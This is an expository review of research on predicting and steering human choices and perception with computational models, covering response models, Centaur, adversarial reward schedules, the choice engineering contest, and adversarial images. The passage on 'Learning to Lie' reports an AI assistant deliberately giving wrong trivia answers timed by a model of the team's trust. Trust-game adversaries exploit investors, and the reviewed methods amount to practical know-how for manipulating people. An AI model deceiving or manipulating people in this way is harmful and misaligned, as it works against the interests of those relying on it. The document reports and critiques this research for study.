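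Other researchers think Barrett and her colleagues go too far. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to appear in particular settings, such as weddings or sporting events, and that about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that faces carry some information about the situation. But the software recorded settings rather than feelings, and guesses about one person can still often be wrong even when an association holds across millions of videos.

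Wearable sensors detect strong arousal fairly well. In *Introducing WESAD* (2018), Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues recorded pulse, sweating, breathing and movement while 15 people gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel, watched funny clips, or sat quietly. Their best program distinguished stress from the other two conditions with 93% accuracy, and all three conditions from each other with 80%. Stress may be harder to detect in daily life, because an annoying email is a much milder stressor than public speaking and climbing stairs also raises the pulse. Identifying a specific emotion is harder still. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel, Sands and colleagues combined 202 studies and found no distinctive bodily pattern for any emotion they examined, including anger and fear.

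### From a learning rule to a response model

A response model usually states its prediction as a probability for each thing the person might do next. The learning rule from the previous section becomes one with a single addition. If V_A and V_B are the rewards a person expects from options A and B, the probability of choosing A is:

p(A) = e^(βV_A) / (e^(βV_A) + e^(βV_B))

The number β sets how strictly the person follows their expectations. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always take the option they expect more from. If V_A is 0.6, V_B is 0.4 and β is 5, the model predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. After each choice, the learning rule updates V and the model makes a new prediction.

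Neural networks can learn patterns in people's behaviour from data without being given a rule. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, used one to predict people's moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. The network had only two layers of five units and carried information forward from one move to the next. It predicted the moves better than two standard statistical models did.

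The most informative comparison is in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, by Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues. In the study, 862 people made more than 600,000 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best model based on the learning rule, which also included forgetting and a tendency to repeat choices, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been trained on. A general-purpose neural network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

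Eckstein and colleagues then replaced the parts of the simple model one at a time. Letting a network learn its own formula for updating V raised accuracy only slightly, to 60.8%. Letting the update for one option depend on the expected value of the others raised it to 65.4%. Adding a flexible memory of past rewards and choices closed the rest of the gap. So the simple model's main fault was that it reduced a person's whole history to one running average per option.

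This matters for stimulus sequences, because the same reward has different effects after different histories. A person who had received 40 points and then 60 from an option was more likely to stay with it than one who had received 80 and then 60, as if expecting the rise to continue. A running average predicts the opposite. A planner using the simple rule would therefore get the order of rewards wrong. Even the best model missed almost a third of choices, however, and the researchers fitted it to the whole group rather than to each individual. (Amir Dezfouli and colleagues have used a neural response model to plan rewards that bias people's choices.)

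### Centaur

Those models each handle one or two tasks, whereas Centaur is meant to cover many. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which means they continued its training on more specialised data. The data, called Psych-101, consist of transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then describes each step in words, such as which slot machine the person picked and how many points they got. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the words that record participants' choices, not the instructions or other text in the transcripts.

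Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood:

L = −(1/T) × [log p(choice 1) + … + log p(choice T)]

Here p is the probability the model gave to a person's choice just before they made it. A lower L is better, and e^(−L) converts it back into a typical probability. Centaur's L was 0.44, or a probability of about 64%. Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.58, or 56%, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56, or 57%. Centaur's advantage was moderate, but it beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

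Centaur also predicted people's choices in some new tasks. Psych-101 includes a game in which people fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still predicted choices well when the story was about magic carpets instead. It also did well on a game with three slot machines after training on games with either two or more than three. On logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur predicted answers better than Llama but typically assigned a probability of only about 19% to the answer people chose.

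In these tests, Centaur was always given the person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. A planner looking several steps ahead must feed the model's own predictions back in, because the later choices haven't happened yet. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a game in which the better of two options switches halfway through. A model that repeats the person's last choice will be right on most turns, because people mostly repeat themselves. When the same model runs on its own predictions, it picks one option and may never respond to the switch.

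Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur alone on such a game and found that it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. They compared it with data simulated by a learning rule, not with data from people. They did use human data for a second game, the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur did not reproduce that pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people on the same task (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, which may partly explain why their results conflict. On a card-sorting test not included in Psych-101, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and also behaved more like people.

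Another criticism, more relevant to steering, is that Centaur may predict people's choices without relying much on the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's past choices, such as repeating or alternating, and that it still beats specialised models when given no task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would no longer have matched the participants, who never saw it, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models did.

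The Zhejiang team concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because Centaur predicted significantly better with the correct instructions than without them, so it makes some use of them. But instructions are a stimulus, and if completely changing them alters the predictions too little, a planner can't rely on Centaur to compare the effects of different messages.

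Whether Centaur models cognition matters less here, because a planner needs only to predict behaviour. In the preprint *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues called the model the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Pirolli and other researchers replied in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that it was heading toward a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and noted that the published paper had toned the claim down. Other evidence about simulated participants is more favourable. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from fifty experiments on participants that Centaur simulated. The researchers then ran ten further experiments with real people, and report that such theories can hold for them too. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's simulated data as often hard to distinguish from human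 data, but still recommends checking any simulator continually against real people.

### Predicting real lives

Laboratory games have few options and clear rules. The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction outside them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each family, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the rest. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers scored predictions with:

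R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the average)

Entries were scored by R², where a perfect prediction scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 by less than 3%. A simple model with four variables, three of them facts about the mother at the child's birth, did almost as well as the best entries.

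More data may not solve the problem. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, describe a similar contest to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years, using surveys and records covering the whole population. Accuracy was again modest, and they think small samples are unlikely to be the main reason. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families at length and traced failed predictions partly to events after data collection and to circumstances the surveys had missed.

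These contests involved predicting events years away that also depend on landlords, employers and luck. Predicting someone's next click is much easier, and a system that does this can correct itself a second later. The poor results are therefore evidence mainly against plans to steer the course of someone's life using a large file of facts about them.

### Forecasting is not knowing what a stimulus would do

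If 80% of visitors to a website would choose option A anyway, a program that always predicts A is 80% accurate but gives no information about how to change anyone's choice. Similarly, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the Fragile Families training data had been evicted, so always predicting "no eviction" would be right about 94% of the time but would not help prevent an eviction.

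Now suppose the website's owner wants more people to choose B and has two possible messages. The first raises the share choosing B to 30%, and the second lowers it to 10%. The program predicts A whichever message people see, so it is 70% accurate with the first and 90% accurate with the second. An owner who picked the message with the more accurate predictions would pick the wrong one. A cruder model that included only whether each message raises or lowers the share choosing B could pick the right one.

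Even a model that takes the stimulus into account can mislead. A phone company might send discounts to the 200 customers who seem most likely to leave. If half of them leave, compared with 10% of customers who got no discount, a forecasting program will correctly associate the discount with a higher chance of leaving. But if 60% of the 200 would have left without it, the discount prevented 20 departures. The program estimates the chance of leaving among customers who happened to get a discount, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(leave | discount). A planner needs the chance of leaving if the company sends a discount regardless of who would normally receive one, which Pearl writes as P(leave | do(discount)).

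Two field experiments in *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) showed that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the ones a retention offer could keep. Targeting customers by their risk of leaving therefore costs companies money, and they would do better to target those most sensitive to the offer. Similarly, in the gym study in the previous section, the most predictable gymgoers responded least to the programme.

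The usual remedy is to assign stimuli at random and compare the results, as bandit algorithms do on a large scale. Psych-101 has an advantage because experimenters decided what its participants saw. A model trained on it could in principle learn the effects of stimuli, but only of the kinds the experimenters used.

### Covariate shift

That last restriction is an example of covariate shift, in which a model fails on inputs unlike its training data. Strictly, the relation between stimulus x and response y stays the same but the mix of stimuli changes, so p_use(x) differs from p_training(x). The model has had no chance to learn the relation for the new stimuli.

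Suppose an exercise app has sent people up to three reminders a day, and each extra reminder added four minutes of walking. If the app sent ten, most people would mute it. The data on up to three reminders couldn't have revealed this, and a straight line through that data predicts 40 extra minutes of walking from ten reminders.

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) found a serious failure of this general kind in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. They trained programs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. Within the clinical trial that supplied the training data, the predictions were accurate. In other trials of similar drugs, they were no better than chance. (The patients and the way they responded may both have differed between trials, so covariate shift may be only part of the explanation.)

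Steering itself tends to cause covariate shift. A planner searches for the stimulus with the largest predicted effect, and a model's largest predictions are often overestimates made where it has little data. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to choose a stimulus whose effect the model has overestimated. Once a person notices the steering, counter-control can also make old data on them misleading, even for familiar stimuli. To reduce the risk of error, the planner can stay close to stimuli it has already tested, but it then gives up the unusual sequences on which the strongest claims depend. It can instead test new stimuli on the person in small steps, but this takes time and gives them more chances to notice.

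## Planning a sequence of rewards and cues to bias choices

A planner can be trained on a response model instead of on people, then used on someone new. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in three laboratory tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained their planner with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which choices earn the highest score over a whole sequence. They call the planner an adversary, although they also trained one to bring about a fair outcome.

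### Training an adversary on a model of people

Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened, to records of people doing each task under ordinary conditions. After each choice, the network updates its summary with the person's action, whether it earned a reward and what is now on the screen. It then gives a probability for each action the person might take next. The researchers limited the networks to ten units to reduce covariate shift, because the adversary was likely to produce sequences unlike any in the records.

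Next they froze the network and let the adversary practise on it. In two of the three tasks, the adversary learned to estimate a quantity called Q:

Q(x, u) = E[ r + max Q(x′, u′) ]

Here x is the situation, which includes the network's summary of the person's history and the number of trials so far. As in the control loop, u is the stimulus and r is the planner's score, for example 1 if the person picks the target and 0 if not. After the person responds, the situation becomes x′, and "max" means the adversary then uses the best stimulus available, u′. Q is the total score the adversary can expect from now until the end if it uses u now and the best available stimulus on each later trial.

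Learning these values took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than volunteers could provide, so the adversary was trained against the response model instead. The researchers then recruited new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In these sessions, the response model only tracked each person's choices and updated its summary, which the adversary used to pick the next stimulus.

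### Hiding rewards where nobody will look

In the first task, people chose between two buttons on a screen. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had not. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether to put a reward on the left button, the right button, both or neither. It aimed to make the person choose one button, the target, as often as possible.

The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each button over the session, so it could not reward the target button every time and the other button never. Once a button had received 25, the software added no more. If the number of trials left equalled the number of rewards a button still needed, the software placed a reward on that button in every remaining trial. But a reward counted toward the 25 even if the person pressed the other button and never found out about it.

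A made-up example with eight trials shows how an adversary can use this. The adversary must place two rewards on each button, the same proportion as 25 in 100, and its target is the left button. The person learns by the rule described earlier, with α = 0.5, and chooses by the formula in the previous section, with β = 5. At the start, they expect no reward from either button.

| Trial | Chance of pressing left | Where the adversary puts a reward | What the person presses | What the person sees |
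|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Left | Left | Reward |
| 2 | 92% | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 3 | 78% | Neither | Left | Nothing |
| 4 | 65% | Neither | Right | Nothing |
| 5 | 65% | Left | Left | Reward |
| 6 | 94% | Right | Left | Nothing |
| 7 | 80% | Neither | Left | Nothing |
| 8 | 67% | Neither | Left | Nothing |

Each button carried two rewards, but the person found both of the left button's rewards, in seven presses, and neither of the right's. The adversary placed the right button's rewards on trials 2 and 6, straight after wins on the left, when the chance that the person would press right was only 8% and 6% respectively. The person did press right on trial 4 but got no reward, and then won on the left on the next trial. The adversary also needed some luck, because the person would have missed the first reward on the left if they had pressed right on trial 1.

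Dezfouli and colleagues found similar tactics when they ran their adversary against the model of human choices. In one run, it rewarded the target repeatedly at first, then only occasionally. This saved rewards for later and had little effect on the choices. It also used up the other button's rewards while the simulated person strongly favoured the target. In another run, the simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other button and getting no reward. The adversary put a reward on the other button immediately after each such attempt, when the simulated person was likely to be going back to the target. The adversary learned all these tactics in training, without the researchers programming them.

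The adversary led 157 people to choose the target on 70% of trials on average. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% they would expect if people divided their choices equally. They did not run a comparison group with randomly placed rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the model, about six points higher than with people. The researchers suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test, and covariate shift could also have contributed.

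The adversary's success depended heavily on the response model used to train it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary on simulated learners that followed Q-learning, a standard method with a learning rule like the one above. It reached 73.4% against those learners but only 58.1% against the model of human choices, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that model. The researchers ran this comparison on the model, not on people. In the opposite test, the adversary trained on human data reached only 55.2% against Q-learners. A planner built on the wrong model of how people learn can therefore lose most of its power, even in a task with two buttons and one kind of reward.

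### Rearranging signals and exploiting trust

In the second task, the adversary controlled only the order of a series of shapes, not any rewards. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for one, such as an orange circle, but not for another, such as a blue triangle. The "go" shape made up 90% of the series, so pressing became routine. The adversary tried to arrange the shapes so that people made as many mistakes as possible, but it didn't adjust the order in response to what they did (open-loop steering).

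To train the adversary, the researchers used data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. Those people had made more mistakes on the rare shape later in the session, so the adversary placed more of the rare shapes toward the end. It did not put them all there, probably because people would then have needed to stay alert for only a short time.

The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is 23% more, but only 2.2 extra errors in 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention. They also collected the random-order data beforehand instead of randomly assigning people to the two conditions, so part of the difference could come from who took part. The result is still some evidence that order alone can affect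 behaviour, because both groups saw the same shapes in the same numbers.

The third task was a ten-round trust game in which a person played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

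A trustee that wants to make money has a reason to be generous early. Suppose there are only two rounds and the investor first sends 10 units, which become 30. If the trustee keeps everything, it gains 30, but the investor may send nothing in the second round. If it returns half, it gains only 15, but the investor may then send all 20 units available in the second round. Those become 60, and the trustee can keep them all, for a total of 75.

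The 232 people who played with random repayments tended to invest more after a larger repayment. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible used this tendency when playing with 209 new people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little in an early round, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

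Another adversary, which 155 people faced, was designed to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. When a person invested 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, leaving both players with roughly 20 units for that round. It too repaid more in the early rounds, because an investor who sends fewer than 5 units ends the round ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. The gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary. The researchers had changed only what the adversary was scored on, so the same method could produce exploitation or fairness.

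### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-button task comes from a contest in which the organisers tested different researchers' schemes on real people. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the contest in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find out whether quantitative models steer choices better than rules of thumb. "Choice architecture", a term popularised by the economist Richard Thaler, means influencing people's choices without changing what the options are worth, usually by using general psychological principles. Dan and Loewenstein called it "choice engineering" when it is done with a quantitative model. One of their examples is a professor who knows which guest lecturers are interesting and has to spread them over the year so that students keep coming.

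Each participant made 100 choices, and each entry had to place exactly 25 rewards on each button. The entry with the highest average share of target choices would win. The contest had a static track for open-loop sequences and a dynamic track for closed-loop programs. According to the announcement, the organisers would judge the two tracks as separate competitions.

About 6 × 10^46 fixed sequences satisfy the rules, too many to test more than a tiny fraction on people. An entrant with a model of how people choose can search for good sequences by computer. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this on a simulated person who followed Q-learning. Under a simple rule of thumb, which put all the target button's rewards at the beginning and all the other button's at the end, the simulated person chose the target 55% of the time. A sequence optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, but one optimised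 for a different model, CATIE, produced only 53%. Letting the planner react to each choice increased the share to 70% with the correct model but did not help with the wrong one, which produced 52%.

The results appeared in two 2025 papers in *Nature Communications* that seem at first to conflict. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that choice engineering was the most successful method. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the paper, the winning schedule was based on CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model named after the tendencies it combines. CATIE had produced a poor schedule in the 2019 simulation because the simulated person followed a different rule. Its success with real people suggests that, in this task, they behave more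 like CATIE than like a Q-learner.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) reported in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their contest entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), outperformed every other entry without using a quantitative model of choice. The idea came from colleagues who tried the team's early schedules and, as one of the designers recalls in the blog post *Behind RaCaS*, kept saying they thought they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that people would stick with a button if they could find a pattern in it.

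RaCaS starts by rewarding every second press of the target. It rewards every third press from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26 and every fifth from trial 41, so a person who works out the pattern soon faces a slightly harder one. The rewards become more frequent again in the last 40 trials. If the person presses the other button, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when they return to the target and stay with it. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw the person back to the target.

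Most of the other button's rewards are on trials when the target also has one. A person who has learned the pattern expects a reward from the target then and has little reason to choose the other button. Any remaining rewards are on the final trials.

The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, a little over twice as often as the other button. The team entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time.

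### Whether the two winners competed under the same rules

Both papers describe the same contest. The winning schedules had the same number of choices and rewards, and the participants all came from Mechanical Turk. But RaCaS was in the dynamic track and could react to what each person did. The organisers' claim appears to concern the static track, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a 2023 preprint of the organisers' results as covering only that track. If so, the two papers report the winners of different tracks, and both claims can be true.

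Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also compared entries across the tracks and found that the two versions of RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points, which implies the static winner scored around 65%. But RaCaS had the advantage of a closed loop, so this comparison can't show that intuition about people is better than a quantitative model.

The static track provides a fairer comparison between the two approaches. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules, which they designed by intuition. They put many of the target's rewards early and some of the other button's rewards just after a win on the target, when they expected people to stay with the target. *Behind RaCaS* gives the best of these schedules about 64% and calls its difference from the winning CATIE schedule statistically insignificant, but the Hebrew University press release claims that the CATIE schedule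 significantly outperformed those based on intuition. Both statements could be correct if the organisers compared the winner with the intuitive schedules as a group. Either way, the best model seems to have had little or no advantage over the best intuitive schedule.

The results with real people and with simulated ones are easier to compare side by side.

| How the planner placed rewards | Could it react? | Who made the choices | Share choosing the target |
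|---|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other's last | No | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
| Optimised for Q-learning | No | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
| Optimised for Q-learning | Yes | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| RaCaS team's best fixed schedule | No | People | About 64% |
| RaCaS | Yes | 262 people | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Yes | 157 people | 70% |

RaCaS and the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues achieved almost the same result in the same task, although nobody has compared them on the same group of people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one neural network on 484 people's choices and a second to exploit the first. RaCaS was a set of rules that two researchers wrote from a hunch and adjusted through informal tests. Machine learning did not clearly surpass good human intuition in this task, but it may have a greater advantage in tasks that people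 understand less well.

It is less certain that people's liking for patterns made RaCaS work. The algorithm also hid the other button's rewards, which can produce a preference by itself, as the eight-trial run shows. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues recognise that this happened. As people tried the other button less, the program could hide more of its rewards, so the button seemed worse whenever they tried it. They also acknowledge that people may have preferred the target because it felt less risky or gave them a sense of control. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied how regular the rewards were while keeping the amount people found the same.

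### Steering a partner in a shared task

The experiments described so far used isolated choices, and the planner controlled nearly everything that the person saw. Before the competition papers appeared, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) had already tested a somewhat richer setting in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and score points by cooking and delivering soup. The program controlled one cook and could influence the other player only through that cook's behaviour, such as where it stood and what it put down.

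Hong and colleagues trained the program on recordings of pairs of people playing together, without letting it practise on people or a simulator, which is what "offline" means in the title. For one part of the study they used only 25 recordings. In some, a player put a plate down on a counter, and in others a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. None showed a player deliberately putting a plate near a partner to get the partner to serve the soup, but the program could find this tactic by combining the two behaviours. To limit the risk of errors in situations with little data, the training method lowered the estimated value of actions that were rare in the recordings.

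In another part of the study, tomato-only soups earned double points. The program also estimated the partner's current strategy from their recent moves. The program's cook stood in the way when the partner headed for the onions, then went back to work when the partner switched to tomatoes.

The researchers tested both programs with the same 10 people, and in both parts the pairs scored more than pairs that included a program trained only to imitate human players. To check whether the second program had changed its partners' behaviour, they also paired it with a scripted partner that always went for onions. Its advantage over the other programs largely disappeared, which suggests that its higher scores with people came from influencing them, not just from better cooking. With 10 participants, the study provides little evidence of how many people would respond this way. Participants also had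 little reason to resist, because the program was steering them toward a higher shared score.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied how an AI assistant could influence people against their interests. Teams of three answered trivia questions with the assistant's help. After an honest opening phase, the assistant deliberately gave some wrong answers, choosing when to do so with a model of how much the team trusted it. The 25 teams scored lower on average than their earlier rounds would have predicted. Random mistakes might also have lowered their scores, so it is more useful to compare two versions of the attack. The version with the more accurate model of trust harmed the teams' performance significantly more.

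The teams also came to trust the assistant less as it made more errors, but by then it had already lost them points. They learned the correct answer after every round, which helped them notice the errors, but the assistant also relied on those answers to plan. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, where people often wait a long time to find out who was right.

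### Stakes, exits and warnings

In the two-button task, people's only reason to prefer one button was money, and the amounts were small. RaCaS participants who divided their choices fairly evenly between the buttons found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. Being steered therefore cost the second group about three and a half cents. This was enough to show that people would give up some profit, but not whether they would let a pattern of rewards guide their choice of job or medical treatment. Someone with more to lose might keep records or ask a friend for advice.

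Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with the evidence on nudges, which are small, deliberate changes to how everyday options appear. They cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because averaging 100 choices by each person removes much of the random variation that makes effects look small in ordinary life. But the contrast suggests that controlling every reward in a simple task produces much larger effects than most real planners could expect.

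These experiments also provide little evidence about how steering works when people can leave. Mechanical Turk workers can abandon a task, but they generally have to finish it to get paid. The trust game came closest to letting people leave, since a suspicious investor could keep all 20 units every round, and the profit-seeking adversary had to give up some of its early gains to prevent that. Outside the laboratory, even a small chance that people will leave at each step adds up over a long sequence. If 1% of the remaining users close an app at each step, only about 37% will remain after 100 steps.

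A planner can account for people quitting if its model includes that possibility. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) for programmes such as physiotherapy, where patients have to make an effort for a long time before they see much benefit. In their model, a patient who gives up never returns, so the planner must learn what helps that patient within tens or hundreds of interactions. They tested the method only on simulated patients. Real people differ in how quickly they lose patience, so the planner might have to learn what drives a particular person away before that person leaves.

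None of the experiments compared people who knew that a planner was trying to steer them with people who did not. A warning might make some participants explore more. In the two-button task, warned participants could also protect themselves completely by tossing a coin before each choice. They would then choose each button 50% of the time on average, however the rewards were arranged, and would collect an average of 25 of the 50 rewards, about as many as the people who played against RaCaS.

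## Images and sounds designed to alter perception or brain activity

The planners in the previous section influenced people through rewards, signals and repayments they could see and weigh up. In stronger versions of the claim, a stimulus makes people act without giving them a reason to. Nobody has demonstrated a stimulus like the one in Bill Jackson's example of arbitrary behavioural control, where a burst of dial-up noise moves your arm whether or not you want it to. But researchers have used neural networks to design pictures that bias what people report seeing, and pictures and sentences that raise activity in chosen parts of the brain.

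### How to make an adversarial image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and gives a probability for each category on a list, such as "dog", "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. A computer stores each dot of a colour picture as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The designer starts with a photograph x of, say, a dog and looks for a set of small changes δ:

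choose δ to maximise p(cat | x + δ), with every change between −ε and +ε

The limit ε keeps the picture close to the original. The designer can use the network's equations to calculate how a small change to each number would affect the probability of "cat". The designer then changes every number slightly in the desired direction, recalculates, and repeats.

These changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture 256 dots wide and 256 high contains 196,608 numbers. If moving any one of them one level in the right direction raises the network's score for "cat" by 0.0001, moving all of them two levels raises it by about 39. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by less than 0.1. Designed speckle therefore often makes a network mislabel a picture when random speckle of the same strength rarely would.

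### Whether the images work on people

People will still recognise a dog in a clear photograph with a little speckle added. To detect a weaker influence, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked questions that the photograph's content could not answer. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one copy so that neural networks would tend to classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other so that they would tend to classify it as a truck. Participants had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette.

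When no pixel value in the picture had changed by more than 2 levels, people chose in the intended direction on 52% of trials. A neural network that was not used to design the images did so on 85.3%. If every choice either follows the alteration or is a guess, the alteration decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Larger alterations affected people more. Across four sizes, up to 16 levels, the average bias was about 6 percentage points.

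The bias is small but probably real. The same pair of pictures drew different answers depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so people weren't simply choosing the more distorted copy. In another experiment, 396 people compared a designed alteration with its mirror image, which is equally strong but no longer lines up with the photograph, and they again leaned in the predicted direction. But participants made few mistakes when naming what a single picture showed, even with the largest alterations. The alterations swayed choices between options that people had almost no other way to tell apart.

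Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population, and that a program could produce such images automatically. However, they tested only physical categories. Altering a politician's photograph might make it look slightly more cat-like, but they did not know whether an alteration could make the politician look more trustworthy.

An earlier dispute shows how much these results depend on the answers people can choose from. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone used "fooling" images, which are mostly abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. They reported that around 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). In the experiment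 with 48 possible labels, participants had counted as agreeing if they matched the network on just 2 of 48 images. By that measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with the network. The average participant matched it on about 10% of images, where guessing would give 2%.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which people chose one of four labels for each image. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". People chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time when the other three labels came at random from a list. When the other labels also suited the picture (a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For images that resembled television static, agreement was at chance.

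The results don't contradict the 52%, because these images were not subtly altered photographs. Dujmović and colleagues accept that subtle alterations can have a small effect on people. But their experiments show that a high rate of agreement may mean only that the experimenter offered easy alternatives.

### Networks that see more as people do

Designers can produce much larger effects with a network that is harder to fool. In adversarial training, engineers repeatedly alter a network's training pictures to mislead it, while teaching it the correct labels. Most small speckle doesn't change the resulting "robust" network's answers, and the alterations that do tend to contain shapes and textures that people also recognise.

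Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust neural networks to alter photographs of animals, then showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people which of nine kinds of animal it was. With the strongest alterations, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Alterations of the same strength from an ordinary network did not steer people towards the target animal. Even with photographs taken from the internet and social media, people reported the target 55% of the time.

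The strongest alterations visibly add features of the new animal. Spread evenly over the picture, they would change each number by about 20 levels, ten times the smallest limit in the omelette experiment. Someone who answers "cat" after a program has drawn cat features onto a dog has arguably described the picture correctly, so as a way of steering people, the method is more like skilled retouching than a hidden trigger. It is still unusually efficient, because blending in a real photograph of the target animal with the same total change had almost no effect.

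Robust networks also differ from people in ways that a planner could easily encounter. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images that two robust networks would confidently put in different categories, such as a lion and a race car. They used four networks to make 1,008 of these images and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories for each image they saw. On the images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other people predicted them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

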